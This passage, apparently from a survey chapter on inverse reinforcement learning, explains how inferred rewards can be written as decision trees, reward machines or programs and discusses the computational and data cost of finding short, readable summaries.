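Ant International also ran a 30-day trial on live payments with two fraud detectors retrained on extra sequences generated by the learned policy. The retrained detectors caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented a further $9,738 in losses. This is good evidence that the sequences are useful for training, but an offline experiment gives more direct evidence about the features. Sequences generated with the full reward improved the company's main detector by 0.39 percentage points on a standard measure of how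 well it ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. When the reward lacked the features that combine an outcome with the next action, the generated sequences made the detector 0.26 points worse. Terms such as "switches cards after a rejection" therefore seem to capture something necessary for imitating fraud well.

However, many of the terms in this reward describe tactics, such as switching cards after a rejection, which makes it closer to a policy than to a statement of goals. That may be all an analyst needs to find suspicious payments. But if the company stopped telling users that a payment had been rejected, fraudsters would presumably still want the money and look for other ways to get it, and the weights on their old tactics would be little help in predicting the new ones.

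## Writing the reward as a decision tree, an automaton or a program

A weighted sum of features can express an exception, such as the outlaw slowing down near the police, only if someone has built that exception into a feature. It cannot express "get coffee before going to the office" if its features describe only the agent's current surroundings. A decision tree can express exceptions directly, an automaton can express the order of events, and a program can do both. All three still need someone to supply terms that a reader understands.

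### Decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a situation, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds a reward. For the robot that patrols thirty doors, the single question "is the front door locked?" replaces a table of a billion entries. The size of the tree depends on the rule. If the robot received a reward of 1 whenever an even number of doors were locked, the reward would always depend on all thirty doors, and the tree would need a leaf for each of the billion states.

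Most work on tree-structured rewards uses comparisons between recordings rather than demonstrations, but the resulting rewards pose the same problem for a reader. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) proposed the approach, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined it and tested it on simulated aircraft.

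Their algorithm first gives each flight a score that fits the comparisons. It then spreads each score evenly over the flight's time steps and sets the reward of a leaf to the average over all the steps that fall in it. Suppose two flights of 20 steps have scores of 40 and 10, or 2 and 0.5 per step. A leaf with ten steps from the first flight and five from the second gets a reward of (10 × 2 + 5 × 0.5) / 15 = 1.5. The algorithm adds questions one at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. Finally, it removes questions that contribute too little.

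Each question is about a single feature, for example "is the altitude below 50?" *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) justifies this restriction by arguing that questions combining several features are far harder to interpret when there are many features.

Bewley and colleagues tested the trees on three tasks: flying in formation with another jet, chasing it as it turned, and landing. They used a known reward function instead of a person to make 1,000 comparisons across 200 flights. The trees had about 20 leaves. The researchers measured how much better than random an agent flew with the true reward, and what share of that improvement it lost with the learned one. With trees, the median loss was 12% for formation flying, 4% for chasing and 5% for landing. With a neural network, it was zero for formation flying and 1.4% for landing.

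The trees did worst on the task with the simplest true reward, a linear function, probably because each leaf holds one number, so a tree can only approximate a slope in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complicated, but they had too few tasks to be sure.

They also closely examined a 17-leaf tree for the chase. The true reward depends on four features, and the tree used all four in broadly the right way. It correctly gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the agent trained with it went below that height in only 8 of 500 flights. But the true reward favours staying 20 units from the other jet, while the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so a reader would get the wrong idea of how closely the agent should follow.

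The tree also contained features that the true reward doesn't use, and one leaf gave a good reward for being far from the other jet. Bewley and colleagues traced that leaf to a single time step in one otherwise excellent flight. The averaging makes such errors likely, because any situation that occurs during good flights gets credit, whether or not it helped. A tree lets someone find such an error and its source. The low reward below 50, by contrast, rested on 49 relevant comparisons, all of which favoured the flight that had stayed higher.

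Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, extended reward trees to images. In their trees, each question is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as pixels, and gives a probability of taking the left branch. This lets an algorithm fit the whole tree at once by gradient descent, but the questions are no longer short enough to read, so a person has to look at which pixels or video frames lead to each branch. The final reward can be the average over all leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or the value of the most likely leaf. A reader can trace the reward to a few decisions only when it comes from the most likely leaf.

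One of Kalra and Brown's tests was CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The true reward requires the pole to be upright and the cart to stay near the middle of the track. A tree with three questions depended almost entirely on the pole's angle, because in the training recordings the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track. An agent trained on the tree's most likely leaf got the maximum score of 200, so nothing seemed wrong. But when it started at the edge of the permitted stretch of track, it scored 7.7, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172. They call this "silent misalignment". A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same fault, but a reader could see the fault in the tree before training any agent.

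The trees became less useful on Kalra and Brown's harder tasks, which were two Atari games and grids in which a handwritten digit in each square determined the reward.

| Task | Tree, most likely leaf | Tree, average over leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with digits 0–3 (% of best possible return) | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Grid with digits 0–9 (% of best possible return) | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
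| Breakout (game score) | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider (game score) | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The tree for four digits had four leaves, and its branches visibly separated the shapes of the digits. The tree for ten digits had sixteen leaves, and Kalra and Brown already found it hard to interpret. In the games, the readable version of the tree did much worse than the network. The game scores leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs, and the trees' scores come from the better of two training methods.

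Even there, the tree helped explain a failure. In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy ship and when they lose a life. The tree assigned a reward of 0 to frames with a yellow flash, and agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

### Reward machines

Suppose a robot moves around a floor divided into cells and gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office. A reward function that depends only on the robot's current cell and action can't express this, because entering the office earns the reward only if the robot has already visited the coffee machine.

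A reward machine adds the missing memory. It is an automaton with a few internal states, usually called nodes to distinguish them from the states of the MDP. Named events move it from one node to another, and each move can produce a reward.

| Node | On "coffee" | On "office" |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no coffee yet | Go to node 2 | Stay |
| 2: has coffee | Stay | Go to node 3 and pay 1 |
| 3: delivered | Stay | Stay |

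A table of the same reward would need an entry for every combination of cell, node and action, or 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 entries. The machine needs only two named events and a labelling that lists the cells where each event happens. A reader who knows where the coffee machine and the office are can skip that list. The thirsty mice in the previous section may call for a similar description, with one node for a mouse that has just drunk and one for a mouse that hasn't.

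*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to recover such a machine from behaviour, without observing its rewards or its current node. The observer knows the labelling and the agent's prefix-tree policy, which describes how the agent behaves in each cell after every possible sequence of events, up to some length.

The agent's action probabilities depend only on its cell and the machine's node. If the agent behaves differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the hallway, the robot tends to head for the coffee machine at first, and for the office once it has coffee. After the delivery, nothing it does earns any more reward, so a maximum-entropy robot wanders at random. These three behaviours require at least three nodes.

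The algorithm turns such facts into a problem for a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Each value records whether a statement such as "coffee moves the machine from node 1 to node 2" is true. The conditions require that every event lead from each node to exactly one node, and that histories that produce different behaviour end in different nodes. The algorithm starts with one node and adds more until a solution exists, so it finds a machine with as few nodes as possible. Finding such a machine is hard in general. The algorithm then uses ordinary IRL to work out the reward for each move.

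Shehab and colleagues prove that the machine they recover produces the same behaviour as the true one after a history of any length, if the observer knows the policy for histories of up to |S| × u² events. Here |S| is the number of MDP states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For the coffee robot this is 100 × 3² = 900 events, and nobody could tabulate the policy for all histories that long. Much shorter histories can be enough. On a 4 × 4 grid where an agent patrolled four rooms in order, the theorem's bound was 256 events, but histories of six events determined everything about the machine except the numbering of its nodes.

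The guarantee covers only behaviour, and a reader may want to know more. In one example, a robot has to stack blocks in configuration *a* and then in *b*, without passing through a forbidden configuration *d*. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through *d*, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random. More than 1,000 four-node machines fitted this behaviour. The smallest machine that fitted had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine, so the robot ends up in the same node whether it has succeeded or failed. A reader can tell which outcome was better only from the rewards the robot gets on the way into that node.

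The labelling is a large part of what the observer has to know in advance. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The solver now chooses a label for every cell as well as the moves between nodes, and the observer compares histories of cells instead of events. In a warehouse with 16 cells, the method correctly separated the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone from the other cells. It also recovered the machine, in which the robot goes back and forth between pickup and drop-off while avoiding the danger zone.

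However, the method can recover the labels only up to renaming. Its output amounts to "event 2 happens in the bottom right cell, event 3 happens in the top left cell, and the agent alternates between them". A person still has to find out what is in those cells and supply the names "pickup" and "drop-off". This is much less work than examining every cell, because the method has already shown which cells matter and which belong together.

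Learning the labels also takes much more data. For the patrol task, histories of nine steps gave 414 million pairs that had to end in different nodes, which took almost 25 gigabytes to store. An active version of the method looks for pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly split, and checks how the agent behaves after each. It needed 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time. The active version works if the observer can find out how the agent acts after any chosen history, as with a simulated robot, but it is of little use with a fixed set of recordings, such as the taxi drivers' trips. The method also assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities, although Shehab and colleagues say that the version with known labels has since been extended to estimated ones.

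A reward machine becomes unreadable when the agent has to remember too much. If the coffee robot had to visit eight offices in any order, the machine would need a node for every set of offices already visited, or 2⁸ = 256 nodes. The instruction "visit all eight offices" is still short, and a program could express it with a list and a loop.

### Programs

Programs can express a wide range of goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent playful goals in the form of scored single-player games, then translated them into a small programming language designed for the purpose. They also built a model that generates new, human-like goals in the same language. Because the researchers worked from people's descriptions of their games, the study doesn't show that an observer could recover the goals by watching someone play.

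*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to recover reward programs from demonstrations. Given examples of expert and random behaviour, the model writes several reward functions in Python. The algorithm scores each program by how well its rewards separate expert states from other states, using the same measure as the algorithm by Fu and colleagues described earlier. It then picks a program, favouring those with high scores, and returns it to the language model with some of the states that the program got wrong. The model revises the program, and the algorithm keeps the best programs for the next round. If necessary, the algorithm also trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behaviour to the examples that should get low rewards.

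Sapora and colleagues ran one set of tests in BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They compared agents trained on GRACE's rewards with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, a standard imitation method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's own. GRACE had eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000.

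| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

These are success rates after training. The comparison makes GRACE seem to need less data than it does, because its programs read a grid that already lists the type and colour of every object, while GAIL's network received images. For both methods, Sapora and colleagues treated only the last state of each demonstration as a success, so a reward program mainly had to describe what those final states had in common.

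GRACE also produced usable rewards for simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with GRACE scored 2,143, compared with 2,212 for the true reward. On a humanoid, GRACE scored 5,809, below the 6,521 that GAIL reached with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model, GPT-4o, had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers involved. In a third set of tests, GRACE learned rewards for using the clock app on an Android phone, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task.

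Some of its mistakes were about the goal itself. For the task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the task with two balls, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. One suitable example of failure is enough to correct such an omission, and a reader who knows the task can spot it in the code. But someone using the program to find out what the task is would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

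*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FLORA, a robotics system that learns from five video demonstrations. The language model GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages, labels them in each recording, and writes programs that measure progress. These programs can refer to positions and distances instead of pixels because FLORA tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects. A separate optimiser adjusts the numbers in each program, such as the distance at which a grasp counts as complete.

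On a real robot arm, agents trained with FLORA for 20 minutes succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg, compared with 8 and 5 for the best neural reward model. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder. After an hour, FLORA agents succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, and agents trained with the neural model in none. The program also worked for two boxes it had not been designed around, which agents opened in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts after half an hour.

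The program form seems to have contributed to this. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that used the same tracked points, the network followed progress in successful demonstrations slightly better. But it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the correct order, compared with 0.80 for the program.

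FLORA's programs, however, describe one route to the robot's goal rather than the goal itself. The robot already gets a reward of 1 for success from another source. FLORA uses the program as the potential Φ in potential shaping and adds bonuses for milestones, which are also a form of shaping. The readable part of the reward is therefore the part that preprocessing could remove. Xu and colleagues point out that the program fails when a peg jams, because the robot has to pull the peg back before trying again and the program penalises moving backwards.

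### Where the names come from

Code can be as hard to interpret as a table. GRACE's reward for setting a timer is easy to follow: it reads the requested time from the instruction, adds 0.2 if the Timer tab is open and up to 0.7 for entering the right digits, and gives 100 when the time on the screen matches. But its reward for Hopper adds and subtracts multiples of "feature 0", "feature 1" and so on, so a programmer can follow every step without learning anything about hopping.

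The comments in the Hopper program are also wrong. According to them, the agent gets a bonus when feature 0 is negative and a penalty when it is positive. But the line for the bonus adds 2 × min(0, x), where x is the feature's value, so it lowers the reward when x is negative. With a smaller penalty further down included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. The program therefore favours values near zero and penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones.

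The search can't correct such errors, because comments and variable names don't affect what a program computes. If we replaced every function name in the timer program with a random letter, it would give the same rewards and get the same score. But changing the text "Timer", which the program searches for on the screen, would change its rewards. Similarly, an early BabyAI program matched a colour word in the instructions to the wrong number in the grid, and the language model corrected it after seeing the program's errors. The demonstrations can be used to test words that a program uses in its calculations, but function names and comments are only the language model's interpretation.

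The language model also influences which concepts appear in the program. Sapora and colleagues credit its prior knowledge for GRACE's ability to learn from so few demonstrations. That knowledge may include the public BabyAI tasks, so they designed three new ones. Even agents trained on the true reward almost always failed two of these, so only the third helps to judge GRACE's reward. In that task, which involved the door that matches the key, agents succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one. One task is not enough to show that GRACE relies on remembered tasks, but its results on the public tasks may overstate how much it infers from behaviour.

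Some of the concepts describe good programming practice more than anyone's preferences. Giving 0.2 for opening the Timer tab helps an agent learn, but a person who sets a timer presumably doesn't value the tab. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) gives a clearer example, from a system that writes reward programs from instructions instead of demonstrations. The instruction is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. The sample program checks for this, but it also requires the cue ball to curve around the black ball and stop near a particular spot, which a comment describes as a beneficial position. Both are sensible pool tactics, but neither was in the instruction. A reader can notice this by comparing the program with the instruction, but has no instruction to check when a program is inferred from demonstrations.

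The pool program relies on smaller programs that detect events such as "ball collision" and "cushion rebound". Memery and Subr start with a list of event names, written by a person or a language model, and search for a detector for each. The two lists worked about equally well at pool, where a language model using the detectors to choose its shots succeeded in 80.7% of tasks with the person's list and 80.4% with the language model's. In another environment the person's list did better, by 54.5% to 45.3%.

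The score that guides this search is higher for detectors that give similar results on similar simulations and differ from the detectors already found. It doesn't measure whether a detector matches its name, and Memery and Subr warn that a high score doesn't guarantee a valid detector. They found some detectors that were active almost all the time, and others that treated a change in position between unevenly spaced frames as speed. A later step provides a partial check by turning the detected events into written summaries and having a language model pick the summary that matches pictures of a simulation. Detectors that help the model choose correctly get more weight.

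## Whether summarising is as hard as inferring the reward

Searching for a short tree, machine or program could be easier or harder than inferring the reward, depending on how we measure difficulty. A task may take a lot of computing time, require many recordings of the agent, or require knowledge that no recording contains. For example, summarising a finished reward table needs no new recordings, but finding its shortest summary can take far more computing time than finding the table did.

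### Computing a table

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how the computing time grows with the size of the input, n. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. At n³ steps, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. If the number of steps is 2^n instead, every extra item doubles the work, and even fairly small inputs would take any computer too long to process.

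An observer who knows the policy and the dynamics can find a fitting reward in polynomial time. For a maximum-entropy agent, log π fits, so the observer only has to take one logarithm per entry of the policy. For an optimal agent, the observer has to solve Ng and Russell's linear inequalities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each inequality as a point in a space with one dimension per state. A reward corresponds to a flat surface through the origin, and it fits if no point lies on the wrong side. Only the zero reward fits if the points surround the origin, but if they all lie to one side of it, infinitely many rewards fit, and finding one is a routine problem in machine learning.

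The running time of these methods is polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with every yes-or-no variable in the description of the world. The solver in the first section took 1.65 seconds for a grid of 256 states. The building with thirty doors has about four million times as many. If the solving time grew only in proportion to the number of states, solving the building would take 80 days. If it grew with the cube of that number, it would take about four trillion years.

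An observer who doesn't know the dynamics may also need a very large number of interactions with the environment to infer the reward. Many IRL algorithms guess a reward, train an agent on it by trial and error, compare the agent with the expert, adjust the guess and repeat. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, the number of interactions needed for training grows exponentially with the length of the task. With two actions to choose from at each of 50 steps, there are 2^50 possible sequences, or about 10^15. Such cases resemble a combination lock, which gives no sign of progress until the whole sequence is correct.

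However, the algorithms that Swamy and colleagues propose use the expert's recordings to start the learner in states that the expert visited, which reduces the number of interactions needed to a polynomial. The drawback is that small errors can add up in proportion to the square of the task's length. These results concern how well the learner imitates the expert, which the observer may not need to do, but they suggest that the repeated training in many IRL algorithms uses more interactions than necessary.

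### Finding the shortest summary

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, even though finding one may take much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

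Finding the smallest reward machine is hard in this sense. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has lists of named events and the reward that followed each one. They ask whether some machine with at most k nodes reproduces the rewards in every list. It is easy to check a proposed machine by running it, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which follows from a theorem about automata by E. Mark Gold. The observer already knows the rewards, so all of this difficulty comes from summarising them.

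A similar result holds for decision trees. In 1976, Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that, given a set of yes-or-no tests for identifying an unknown object, finding the tree that needs the fewest tests on average is NP-complete. Later researchers proved similar results for finding the tree with the fewest leaves that fits a set of labelled examples.

Much of this difficulty comes from gaps in the record. If the observer has a complete reward machine that is merely too big, a computer can shrink it to the smallest equivalent machine in polynomial time by merging nodes that give the same rewards after every possible sequence of events. A computer can also find the smallest tree for a complete table in polynomial time, at least in principle. For the building, a partial description lists each door as locked, unlocked or unspecified, so there are 3^30 partial descriptions. The computer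 can find the best tree for each one by trying every question and adding the sizes of the best trees for the two possible answers. This takes roughly 190,000 times as many steps as the table has entries, which is polynomial in the size of the table but still impractical for thirty doors, although ten doors would take only a moment.

When the record has gaps, the observer can fill each one with whatever value shortens the summary. These choices affect one another, and every known exact method may have to search exponentially many combinations. Someone summarising the result of IRL has similar freedom even with a complete table, because potential shaping lets them change nearly every entry. Shehab and colleagues point out that finding the sparsest solution to a set of linear constraints is hard in general.

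No algorithm can find the shortest program for every table, however long it runs. If one could, we could use it to write a program that goes through all possible tables in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million characters. Our program would need only a few thousand characters, yet it would print a table that no program of under a million characters can print. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist. A search like GRACE can still find short programs, but in general nobody can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist.

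All of these results are about the worst case, and a summary that a person can read is small by definition. The coffee robot's machine has three nodes and two events, which can be connected in only 3^6 = 729 ways. With four nodes and three events there are about 17 million ways, which a computer can still check one by one. With ten nodes and five events there are 10^50, but few people could make sense of such a machine anyway. Satisfiability solvers extend the range further by ruling out many candidates at once. Xu and colleagues say that even these solvers don't scale to large problems, so in practice one often has to settle for a fast method that finds a fairly small machine. A summary that is slightly longer than necessary matters little unless someone draws a conclusion from its length, such as that the agent has exactly three goals.

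### A reward that changes as rarely as possible

Some kinds of short summary are easy to find exactly. For example, the algorithm by Shehab and colleagues finds, for a maximum-entropy agent, the fitting reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the end of the recording, finding the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain. It then records a change and starts a new stretch from there.

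Suppose an agent looks for water until step 35 of 50 and then heads home. The algorithm tests whether one reward explains steps 25 to 50, finds that none does, tries a later starting point, and keeps halving the range until it reaches the step where the reward changed. Each test involves solving a system of linear equations, because the formula for the rewards that fit is linear in the unknown rewards and values. For a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, the largest possible system has 6,250 equations and 1,375 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can solve quickly. A recording with five changes takes a few dozen tests.

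Taking the longest possible stretch each time gives the fewest changes. A shorter stretch never lets the next one reach further back, because a reward that explains a stretch of behaviour also explains any part of it. If we count changes from the end of the recording, any other solution has its first change no earlier than the algorithm's first, its second no earlier than the algorithm's second, and so on, so it can't reach the start with fewer changes.

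Neighbouring stretches must also give the states the same values at the moment where they meet. We can ensure this by shaping the reward of the earlier stretch with the same potential at every step, which lets us choose any values for the states at the end of that stretch. The behaviour stays the same and the reward stays constant.

The algorithm is fast but needs very accurate knowledge of the policy. In simulations on the 5 × 5 grid, the true reward changed five times. The table shows the average number of changes the algorithm found over ten different rewards.

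| Recorded runs of 50 steps | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the algorithm tends to report too few changes, because it reports one only when no constant reward fits the estimated policy within its margin of error. The number of changes is therefore best read as a minimum. The researchers chose a strict margin. A looser one would presumably need fewer runs but could report changes that never happened.

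The result is also only partly a summary. "The reward changed five times" is easy to understand, but each of the six stretches still has its own table of 125 entries. In this experiment the rewards were random numbers, so there was no short way to describe what had changed.

Shehab and colleagues also look for the reward that needs the fewest features, without knowing the features in advance. Searching for features and their weights at the same time is hard in general, so they instead place the reward tables for successive time steps side by side as the columns of a matrix. If two features are enough, every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns, and the matrix has rank 2. The smallest number of features is the lowest rank the matrix can have for any reward that fits.

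Minimising the rank is still hard, so the method instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so this resembles replacing a count of non-zero rewards with the sum of their absolute values. The new problem is convex, so a standard solver can find its best solution efficiently, though that solution may not have the lowest rank.

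In a simulation with one feature for home and one for water, the method recovered both. When the researchers added walls to the grid, a policy planned from the recovered reward predicted the true agent's paths almost as well as one planned from the true reward, with an average log-likelihood of −1.252 compared with −1.250. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a fixed reward, scored −1.324 even with the true features.

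However, the mathematics determines only which rewards the features can produce together. For example, "home plus water" and "home minus water" can produce the same rewards as "home" and "water". To compare their features with the true ones, the researchers picked the combinations that matched the true features best. Someone studying a real animal would not know the true features and would have to choose between the combinations on other grounds.

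### Explaining a neural network

If the reward is a neural network, even explaining a single output can be hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, single weighted sums and neural networks. All three take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. For a reward, the question could be whether a given state's reward is at least 0.5.

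One type of explanation they study is a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output whatever the rest of the input is. In the patrolled building, "the front door is locked" is a sufficient reason for a reward of 1, whether or not the other 29 doors are locked. The table shows how hard it is to answer three questions about a single output.

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
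|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | As hard as NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Probably harder still |

"Probably harder still" means the problem would probably remain hard even if we could solve NP-complete problems instantly. For a network that reads all thirty doors, the obvious way to check whether the front door alone guarantees the answer is to try all 2^29 combinations of the others, which is more than 500 million. Finding the smallest reason is NP-complete even for a tree, as the third row shows, so a readable form doesn't make every question easy.

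The difficulty also depends on what we assume about the inputs that the reason leaves out. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest reason for a common type of network is NP-complete if those inputs take fixed standard values. The problem is probably harder if the reason must hold for a range of values, and it is also very hard if the reason only has to hold with high probability.

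Allowing exceptions can make explanations harder to compute for trees too, even though people find the word "usually" easy to read. Finding a reason from which we can't drop any fact is less demanding than finding the smallest reason. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), we can find such a reason for a tree in polynomial time if the reason must always hold, but the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, if the reason need only hold with a certain probability.

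These results rule out a fast general method for summarising reward networks. If we could quickly turn any network into an equivalent decision tree, we could use the tree to quickly find the smallest change that alters an answer, which is an NP-complete problem. Particular networks may still be easy to summarise, especially if their rewards follow a simple pattern. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how well people understand a model. For example, a weighted sum of a thousand unnamed features does well in the table, but nobody would learn much from reading it.

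### How many recordings each task needs

Results on how much data IRL needs can be misleading because, in several of them, the observer already knows the policy and the samples only show where actions lead. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), for example, look for one reward, depending only on the state, that makes the known policy optimal in the true environment. They show that, with n states and k actions, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk) is enough if some reward makes every observed action better than the alternatives by a clear margin. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they prove that the number must grow at least in proportion to n log n.

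Such guarantees cover the worst case, and an easy problem may need far less data. Suppose the corridor has a discount factor of 0.9 and each observation starts in a random state. If we leave aside E, where the two actions don't differ, the 2019 formula gives several hundred million observations for 95% confidence. But an observer who knows that each action always has the same result needs to see each of the ten combinations of state and action only once.

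Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for more than one working reward. They want the full set of fitting rewards, for an observer who knows the policy and can try any action in any state. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The number of samples needed in the worst case is then proportional to

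H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. They prove both that no method can do better and that a simple method, which samples everything equally often, does this well. When S is large, doubling the number of states quadruples the number of samples.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study the more common case where the observer has only recordings of the expert. They count errors only as far as they matter along the expert's own paths. Their method adapts a standard technique from ordinary reinforcement learning and needs a number of recordings at most proportional to H³S²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. They conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

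Assuming a short form for the reward can reduce these numbers. In the bound by Zhao and colleagues, one of the two factors of S measures how many value functions the observer has to consider, and it shrinks if the observer can rule most of them out in advance. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) examines rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. It finds that, under this assumption alone, the number of samples of the expert's behaviour must still grow at least in proportion to the number of states if the observer doesn't know the policy and wants the full set of fitting rewards.

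They therefore ask the easier question of how closely a proposed reward fits the behaviour. In their example, someone always picks a muffin, worth 1 to them, over a cake worth 0.99 and a soup worth −1. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake doesn't strictly fit, because it makes the cake the best choice, but choosing the muffin under that reward loses only 0.01. A reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup fits much worse, since choosing the muffin then loses 2.

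If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer can answer this question by estimating only the average of each feature along the expert's paths. The number of demonstrations needed is then at most proportional to H³d/ε², compared with H³SA/ε² for unrestricted rewards. For the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, there were 22 features (d) and more than 300,000 states (S). The data needed to learn the dynamics still grows with the number of states, unless the features also describe the dynamics.

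The easier question also sets a lower standard for answers. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup scores as well as one that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, although the first is completely wrong about the cake and the soup. An observer can't detect this error if the person only ever eats muffins.

Assuming that the reward has a short form has risks too. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the features can't separate the expert's actions from the alternatives, the only weighted sum of them that fits exactly is zero everywhere. Metelli and colleagues show that a restriction can also make the inferred reward very sensitive to small errors. Suppose one door leads to the red room 50.1% of the time and otherwise to the blue room, while another door leads to each room half the time. If an agent chooses the first door and the reward depends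 only on the room, the agent must like the red room at least as much as the blue one. An observer who estimates 49.9% instead of 50.1% will conclude the opposite. Without the restriction, the observer could explain the choice by adding a tiny reward for using that door.

Summarising a finished table requires no behaviour, because the observer can look up any entry or compute it with the network. It may not require most of the table either. Suppose someone suspects that the reward in the patrolled building depends on a single door. There are 60 possible rules, because each of the thirty doors could earn the reward when locked or when unlocked. A wrong rule about another door agrees with the table on half the entries, so its chance of matching twenty entries picked at random is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. Twenty entries out of a billion are therefore almost certain to identify the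 front door. Any errors in the table carry over into the summary, and looking up more entries won't correct them.

### What has to come from outside

Twenty entries were enough only because the observer had limited the search to rules about one door. If the robot earned its reward whenever an even number of doors were locked, none of the 60 rules would match, although a person who thought of "even number" could state the correct rule in one line. The observer can check any rule against the table, but the table doesn't determine which kinds of rules to consider.

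If the vocabulary is wrong, there may be no accurate summary to find. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that earns a reward for taking coffee to an office without hitting an obstacle. The floor has ten cells and the true reward machine is small. But if the robot's sensors wrongly label a second cell as an office and mix up where the coffee and the obstacles are, no reward machine that uses those labels can express the reward. A reward machine responds only to labels, so it can't reward the robot for reaching the real office without also rewarding it for reaching the mislabelled cell. Neither a larger machine nor a faster computer would help. The paper's algorithm updates its estimates of the labels as new sensor readings arrive.

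The observer must also decide what counts as simple. In the corridor, each of the three readings was the simplest under a different cost function, although all three came from equivalent rewards. The hardness results above assume this choice has been made, because they concern finding the smallest tree or the smallest machine.

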